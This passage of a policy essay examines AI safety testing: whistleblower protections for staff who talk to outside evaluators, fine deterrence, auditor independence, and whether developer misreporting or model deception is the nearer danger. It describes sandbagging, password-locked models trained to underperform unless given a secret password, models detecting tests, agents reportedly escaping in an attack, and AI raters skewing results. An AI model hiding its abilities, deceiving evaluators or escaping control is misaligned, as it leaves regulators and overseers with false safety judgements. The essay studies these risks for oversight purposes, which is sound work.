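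The earlier draft isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how much the editing changed. The published version was blunt about the scale of the attack. METR has also continued to publish unwelcome findings about OpenAI. In October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported finding several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. Testers evidently still report problems despite the pressure to keep a developer's goodwill, though that pressure may affect how they write.

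### The employees who talk to testers

Outside testers often need someone inside the company to tell them which records exist. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed him and two other employees who worked on safety.

OpenAI says that the three lost their jobs because they broke its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Korbak and Mikita Balesni, another of the three, believe that they lost them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

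Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee might break a confidentiality policy by sending an evaluator a document that the evaluator needed. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared, what the policy allowed and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches before. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, a safety researcher who has seen three colleagues dismissed will probably hesitate before answering an evaluator's question.

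California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing safety concerns. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger linked to catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. A misleading statement in a system card could break those rules. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

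However, the law protects disclosures only to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. METR and Apollo are none of these. So even if OpenAI did dismiss Korbak and Balesni for what they told evaluators, this part of SB 53 might not help them. An employee who took the same documents to the Attorney General would have a much stronger claim to protection. This is odd when companies are presenting embedded evaluators as observers for the public, and legislators could correct it by adding approved evaluators to the list.

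The EU's protection is wider in some respects. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive covers contractors and former workers as well as employees, so it might also cover a tester who learned of a breach while working at a company. It protects reports made inside the company or to an authority, but protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. A report that meets the conditions may lawfully contain trade secrets. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. It is much less certain how far any of this would protect an engineer employed in San Francisco.

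### What does a false report cost?

Protecting whistleblowers makes it more likely that a regulator will discover a false report and can then impose a penalty or ask a court for one. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

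The EU's fine also covers more kinds of conduct. A developer can be fined for refusing the Commission the access it needs to evaluate a model, as well as for giving the incomplete or misleading answers mentioned earlier, even through negligence.

A company that cares only about money will misreport if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose regulators catch one false report in ten. A $1 million fine then has an expected cost of $100,000, so it deters only misreporting that would gain the company less than that. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, and would deter misreporting that gains less than $60 million.

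| Law | Maximum fine | Gain deterred if regulators catch 1 in 10 | Gain deterred if they catch every one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $3 million |
| Article 101, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $60 million | $600 million |

These sums are small for a company of that size, which takes in about $55 million a day. Suppose a misleading report lets it release a model two weeks early and earn an extra $5 million of profit a day, or $70 million in total. The state fines would not deter it even if regulators caught every false report. The EU's maximum fine would not quite deter it if regulators caught 10% of false reports, but would if they caught 12%, which makes the expected fine $72 million. Better detection could therefore make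 a large difference in Europe, but California and New York would also need larger fines.

The calculation leaves out several things that should make companies more careful. One misleading claim repeated in several documents might count as several violations. Exposure could also bring lawsuits, lost customers and resignations, and other laws can carry heavier penalties. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion over its diesel cars, 4,300 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. On the other hand, the table uses the maximum fine in every case, and regulators rarely impose it. The one-in-ten detection rate is also an assumption, since nobody knows the true rate for AI test reports. It may be far lower for a private test that leaves no trace outside the company.

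### Choosing and paying the tester

Fines matter less if the auditor has no reason to please the company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that payment is only part of the problem, because an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report may also fear losing business. Testing for free doesn't remove that fear, as METR and Redwood's experience at OpenAI suggests. In the Gujarat experiment described earlier, the researchers removed both pressures by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund.

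Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. It calls for companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so it would be hard to tell whether a company had broken it. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means nobody can enforce it. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for its November agreements.

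Illinois has gone further by requiring annual audits from 2028, so a large developer will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by not inviting anyone. It can still look for a lenient auditor, as plants could under Gujarat's old system.

California's approach focuses on who may call themselves an auditor. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom, a policy non-profit, developed the idea of these organisations in 2025. Under its proposal, a government would license them to test whether AI companies met safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that without government oversight they could come to depend on the largest developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing can discourage this if someone checks the auditor's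 work and is willing to revoke its licence. A registry would at least help officials notice if an auditor had approved every model it examined.

The FRONTIER Act would apply a similar approach nationally. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill reached the House on July 23, and its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require companies that train the most capable models to publish information about them, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. In mid-September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a vote in December.

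The bill could also weaken existing protections. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress passed it in that form, federal reviews could replace Illinois's annual audits before the first audit took place. Whether that would be an improvement depends largely on how the verification organisations get their work. Fathom describes its plan as a marketplace, which suggests that developers would choose and pay a licensed organisation themselves. Lenient organisations might then win more customers than strict ones.

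Anthropic itself says that a pooled fund or governments should eventually pay for independent evaluation. The sums need not be large. If a deep audit costs $5 million a year, in line with the estimate by Brundage and colleagues, auditing all six signatories of the White House accord would cost $30 million a year. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. With a fund, someone would still have to decide which tester goes to which company, and a developer that paid into the fund but kept that choice would retain the more important part of its influence.

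## Is developer misreporting the nearer danger?

A shared fund for auditors would help mainly against developer misreporting, and less against a model that can deceive whichever auditor the fund sends. A government deciding which problem to tackle first would want to know which is nearer, but "nearer" has at least four meanings, and the answer can depend on which one is used.

### Four meanings of "nearer"

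Suppose officials could learn exactly what had happened behind each of 1,000 reports about tests of dangerous abilities. They find that the company misled its readers in 50 cases and the model deceived its testers in 5, which makes misreporting ten times as frequent as model deception.

Next they count serious errors, in which a company released a dangerous model without the safeguards it needed. In 48 of the 50 misleading reports, the model would have been safe anyway, so misreporting caused 2 serious errors. All 5 of the deceptive models were dangerous, so model deception caused 5.

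The officials also look at the year before, when they would have found 49 misleading companies and one deceptive model, so model deception was growing much faster. They estimate that compulsory registration of tests would have prevented 40 of the 50 cases of misreporting, while the best remedy for model deception would have prevented one case in five. Misreporting was easier to fix, although registration might not have prevented either of the two serious errors.

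These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can disagree about the nearer danger without contradicting each other. One may point to results missing from system cards as a sign of how often developers misreport, while the other worries about how fast model deception will grow in next year's models.

Many system cards have gaps that any reader can confirm, while there is no confirmed public case of a model hiding a dangerous ability from a real evaluation without being told to. But missing results are easy to notice, and a model that successfully hides an ability goes undetected. Model deception would also look much more common if the definition included cheating to raise scores, which models do fairly often.

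It isn't obvious which problem is easier to fix, either. Registration would require legislation. For sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on examples from the test itself, which a developer could start doing this week. But the researchers warn that hidden abilities may have been easier to restore in their artificial models than in a model with its own reasons to underperform. They also note that their tests had clear right answers. Nobody knows whether the method would work as well on a long, open-ended laboratory task.

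### The case for putting misreporting first

Companies already have a motive to misreport. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest for developers, who want to release capable models quickly but also have to judge whether those models are too risky to release. They say this can pressure safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early to meet a deadline. They also warn about groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. A company could therefore mislead a regulator even if everyone who worked on the report believed it.

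Misreporting also doesn't require an advanced model. An employee can easily leave the invented 74 out of a system card, and companies in other industries misled regulators long before language models existed. Officials, customers, journalists and rival developers all read the same card, so if it omits the 74, they all make the same mistake. Their agreement may then make the conclusion look better supported than it is.

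A recent example concerns the pace of research rather than a score on a test of dangerous abilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own work. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

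The difference could matter to a regulator because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that the company appeared to have crossed it already. That is her reading of the policy, and Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

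METR had criticised Anthropic's reporting on this subject before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the results were of little use for judging the overall risk because of the survey's sample size and the detail and framing of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. METR added that the argument didn't account for the possible danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it.

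Neither finding shows that Anthropic meant to mislead. The February report offered weak support for its conclusion, which is different from reporting a false figure. The August finding is more troubling because the company had fuller information but published a milder account. However, Anthropic also gave METR the private version, which a company determined to hide the difference would be unlikely to do.

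Charnock and colleagues argued in April 2026 that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead". The written record they say could later count against a company is the framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, which covers risks from internal use.

The argument is stronger when a company has to keep reporting. Suppose a company hides a bad result and has a 5% chance of exposure each quarter afterward. After three years, the chance that it has been exposed is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The risk continues because employees leave, outside testers visit, and each new report has to be consistent with the old ones. METR published its comparison of Anthropic's two August reports less than three months after they were written, which suggests that exposure can be fairly quick when someone sees both versions.

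But most outsiders see only the public version and, as Charnock and colleagues concede, may be unable to check it. A company could also follow the procedure in the published framework exactly and still choose a convenient run. Worse, a permanent record gives a company a reason to write vaguely.

The same paper describes several pressures that weaken its argument. If companies had to file a new report after every significant change, they might be tempted to "rush or improperly report" their internal use of models. They may not want to reveal evidence that their safeguards are weak, and may even avoid examining their own practices closely so that they have nothing unfavourable to disclose. The maximum state fines are also small compared with the profit from an early release, so any deterrent would have to come mainly from lawsuits or damage to a company's reputation. The written record probably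 discourages bold lies about things that outsiders will eventually see, but it is much less likely to discourage a company from leaving out a private biology run.

### The case for putting model deception first

A model can deceive even an honest developer. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), a position paper, argues that tests are likely to become uninformative unless their designers account for models that consider the test when deciding how to behave. A company could then publish every run, prompt and transcript and still give the regulator a wrong answer about the model's safety.

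*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a classification of these risks, warns that such a model could also escape rules that depend on capability thresholds. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of research on deception by language models, notes that a model that is honest with users might still deceive evaluators. A good record with the public would therefore be little reassurance.

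Fines can't deter a model, but they can influence how carefully its developer looks for deception. Some sandbagging may begin with the developer's mistakes. To test what a model can do without safeguards, a developer may train it to stop refusing dangerous questions. Taylor and colleagues warn that if this training removes only open refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead. Testers would then see a model that answered their questions but seemed bad at biology. Fines for careless testing would give developers a reason to check for this, but they would do little about a model that defeats the best checks available.

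Deception could also defeat the usual remedy of asking several people to test the same model. Suppose each of three testers has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability through bad luck or a poor prompt. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if the model recognises all three tests and underperforms in each, all three testers miss it. An official who saw three low scores would then have no good reason to feel safer than she had with one, but she would. Testers can respond by using different methods. One who fine-tunes the model on correct answers may find an ability that two others missed when they only asked it questions.

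The argument about growth depends on how fast models improve. According to thezvi, METR estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If hiding an ability mainly takes general skill, models could get better at it sooner than regulators expect. Brundage and colleagues also expect strategic underperformance to become more likely as systems become more capable.

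A model's skill at deception is separate from its tendency to deceive, so a more capable model could be better at sandbagging but less inclined to do it. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that the models of the time might be unlikely to escape even basic monitoring. Astra's results on instructed sandbagging showed that this view is outdated as a claim about skill.

The incentives and opportunities for misreporting may be growing too, so even the strongest argument for worrying more about model deception, that it is a growing threat, isn't one-sided. When METR published its findings in November 2026, Anthropic was preparing a public share sale that KSL said could be the largest ever. A company in that position has more to lose from a bad result. Brundage and colleagues write that as models become more dangerous, developers may publish less about their safeguards and tests to avoid helping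 attackers, which would also make inconvenient omissions harder to notice.

### A simple probability model

The two dangers can be put into one formula. Take a model that really is dangerous. Let m be the probability that it hides its ability from the testers. If it doesn't, the developer has a bad result to report, and d is the probability that it misreports that result. The chance that the regulator wrongly passes the model is:

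m + (1 − m)d

The table applies the formula to two invented situations.

| Situation | m | d | Chance of a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting is more common | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Same, with most misreporting prevented | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.088 |
| Same, with model deception eliminated instead | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model deception is more common | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.335 |
| Same, with most misreporting prevented | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.307 |
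| Same, with model deception eliminated instead | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When misreporting is more common than model deception, preventing four-fifths of it cuts wrong passes by almost two-thirds. Eliminating model deception completely does much less, and a regulator could get the same benefit by reducing the misreporting rate, d, from 0.20 to about 0.16. When model deception is more common, preventing four-fifths of misreporting barely reduces wrong passes.

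Halving d helps more than halving m whenever d is larger than m, because halving d reduces the chance of a wrong pass by d(1 − m)/2, while halving m reduces it by m(1 − d)/2. The better target can therefore change as a regulator makes progress. Once she has cut d to 0.04 in the first situation, m is larger at 0.05, and further effort would do more good against model deception.

It can also change while she waits. Suppose d stays at 0.20 but m starts at 0.05 and doubles every year. Then m equals d after two years and reaches 0.40 after three. If a reliable test for deception takes three years to develop, the regulator should fund the research now, even though misreporting causes most of the errors today.

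The formula leaves out honest mistakes. Suppose there is also a 15% chance that testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability that the model isn't hiding. With m at 0.05 and d at 0.20, the chance of a wrong pass rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 0.35. Preventing all misreporting would reduce it to 0.19, eliminating honest mistakes to 0.24, and eliminating model deception only to 0.32. With these numbers, honest mistakes deserve more attention than model deception.

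It also leaves out any second check. Suppose an outside tester would catch 80% of misreported results but only 10% of deceptive models. The chance of a wrong pass would fall from 0.24 to about 0.083, and model deception would cause more than half of the remaining risk. Good auditing would therefore increase model deception's share of the risk even if models didn't change.

The formula has other omissions that are harder to quantify. It treats every wrong pass as equally harmful, although a model that hides its ability to attack computer networks may do more damage than one whose biology score makes it look safer than it is. It assumes d is the same for every bad result, but a company might be most tempted to hide its worst ones. It also ignores safe models that are restricted unnecessarily. Nobody has measured m or d for the most capable models, so the formula can show what a view about priorities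 depends on, but not which view is right.

It also puts each wrong pass down to either the company or the model, when both may have contributed.

### When both the company and the model are involved

Suppose the developer in the biology example wants an official score of 58 from a model that can get 74. The developer could train the model to answer like a weaker one unless the prompt contains a secret password. Its staff could then use the model's full ability by entering the password, while every log of the official test would accurately show a score of 58.

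Taylor and colleagues used this method, called password-locking, to make the sandbagging models in their contest. A model counted as sandbagging if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with the password than without it. These models were harder to detect when the team trained them to imitate a real weaker model's answers, including how likely that model was to choose each one. Because training had built in the underperformance, the models didn't need to write down a plan for it, and reading their chain of thought would not have exposed one.

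A developer that designs its model to sandbag should be responsible for the deception, as with Volkswagen's test-detecting software. A law that treated all sandbagging as a fault in the model would give a dishonest developer an easy excuse.

A developer might also conceal evidence that its model deceives testers. Suppose its staff read the transcripts and find 16 questions where the model worked out the right answer and then gave a wrong one. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* lists this pattern as a sign of sandbagging. If the company publishes the 58 without mentioning the transcripts, it has misled the official, even though the model has deceived nobody at the company.

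Honest reporting would prevent this error even though the error began with the model. If developers noticed 60% of deceptive models and always reported them, the 0.05 in the earlier calculation would fall to 0.02. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking developers whether they have tested if their models can consistently fool monitors, and how well their models recognise evaluations. A company required to answer would find it harder to stay silent about what its staff had seen, though it could still avoid running the tests.

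The reverse can happen when a developer blames its own negligence on its model. Suppose a released model helps someone with a dangerous task it had failed before release. The company had tested the task with one prompt and stopped, but it now says the model must have been sandbagging. This explanation is tempting because it makes the company look like a victim. It's also hard to disprove, because ordinary mistakes can look deliberate, as they did in the auditing contest.

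A regulator can judge the company's conduct without resolving that question by asking whether its staff used the available checks, such as fine-tuning the model on a few correct answers. If they didn't, the company was careless even if the model was deceptive. California takes a similar approach in its case over the Hugging Face attack. It accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped, so the company would need a better answer than that the agents had acted on their own.

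AI systems that grade tests or help write reports create a less dramatic problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research its models were doing. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the measured work by August, up from under 1% in February.

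Such ratings can be wrong even if everyone is honest. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models are by comparing their mistakes, after correcting for the overlap expected by chance. Models judging other models' answers tended to favour those similar to themselves. A developer's own model may therefore be a poor judge of that developer's other models, even without any plan to help them.

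Suppose Claude leads 200 of 1,000 research tasks, and the model rating them wrongly counts one in ten of the other 800 as led by Claude. The published figure would be 28% instead of 20%. The error could come from an ordinary bias, a deliberate attempt by the model to shape the result, or the company's choice of a rater it expected to be generous. The company's motive would also be unclear, since a high figure might alarm regulators but impress investors. People could detect the error by rating a random sample themselves. In a sample of 100 tasks, they would expect to find about eight that the model had wrongly counted.

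Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work, according to Business Today, and it plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. If it let a model draft the whole report, the evaluators would also need to look for results the model had left out. The company would still be responsible, because it chose to delegate the work and published the report.

### Could an outsider tell these cases apart?

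An official who can test the model under different conditions can learn more than one who has only the score of 58. *From Hallucination to Scheming* recommends comparing a model's behaviour under different incentives and levels of oversight. She might ask the same biology questions after telling the model that a high score would delay its release, and again after telling it that nobody would act on the result. If the model scores 45 in one case and 72 in the other, it is probably responding to the stated consequences.

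If the score stays at 58 each time but rises to 74 with a search tool and more attempts, weak elicitation is a more likely explanation. If it rises only after fine-tuning on a correct answer, the model may have had an ability that the developer hid, deliberately or by accident. None of these tests is decisive, because fine-tuning can improve harmless models too, and a sufficiently capable model might detect the comparison and keep its scores steady.

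| Case | What more testing might show | What could show who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The model sandbags without anyone's help | Scores change with the stated consequences | The model's reasoning, and training records with no sign of a deliberate lock |
| The company trains it to underperform | Scores jump with a password or after fine-tuning | Training data and the staff who prepared it |
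| The company hides signs of sandbagging | The same signs that staff saw | Dated transcripts and messages |
| The company blames the model for a careless test | Scores rise with ordinary tools and more attempts | Logs of what the original testers tried |
| An AI scorer distorts the result | Human markers disagree with it | Records of how the company chose and checked the scorer |

The last column depends mostly on company records and staff, which a test of the model can't replace. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should know how a company's documents were produced and what incentives their writers had. They also warn that less intensive audits are better at finding mistakes than fraud. An auditor in such an audit might discover that 58 was too low but be unable to tell whether the company had been careless or dishonest.

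Evaluators with deep access can still be unsure what the evidence shows. METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal data, but found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

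METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR had complete independence to form its conclusions. He defends the redactions by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their research, but he accepts that redacting them makes METR's work harder to check.
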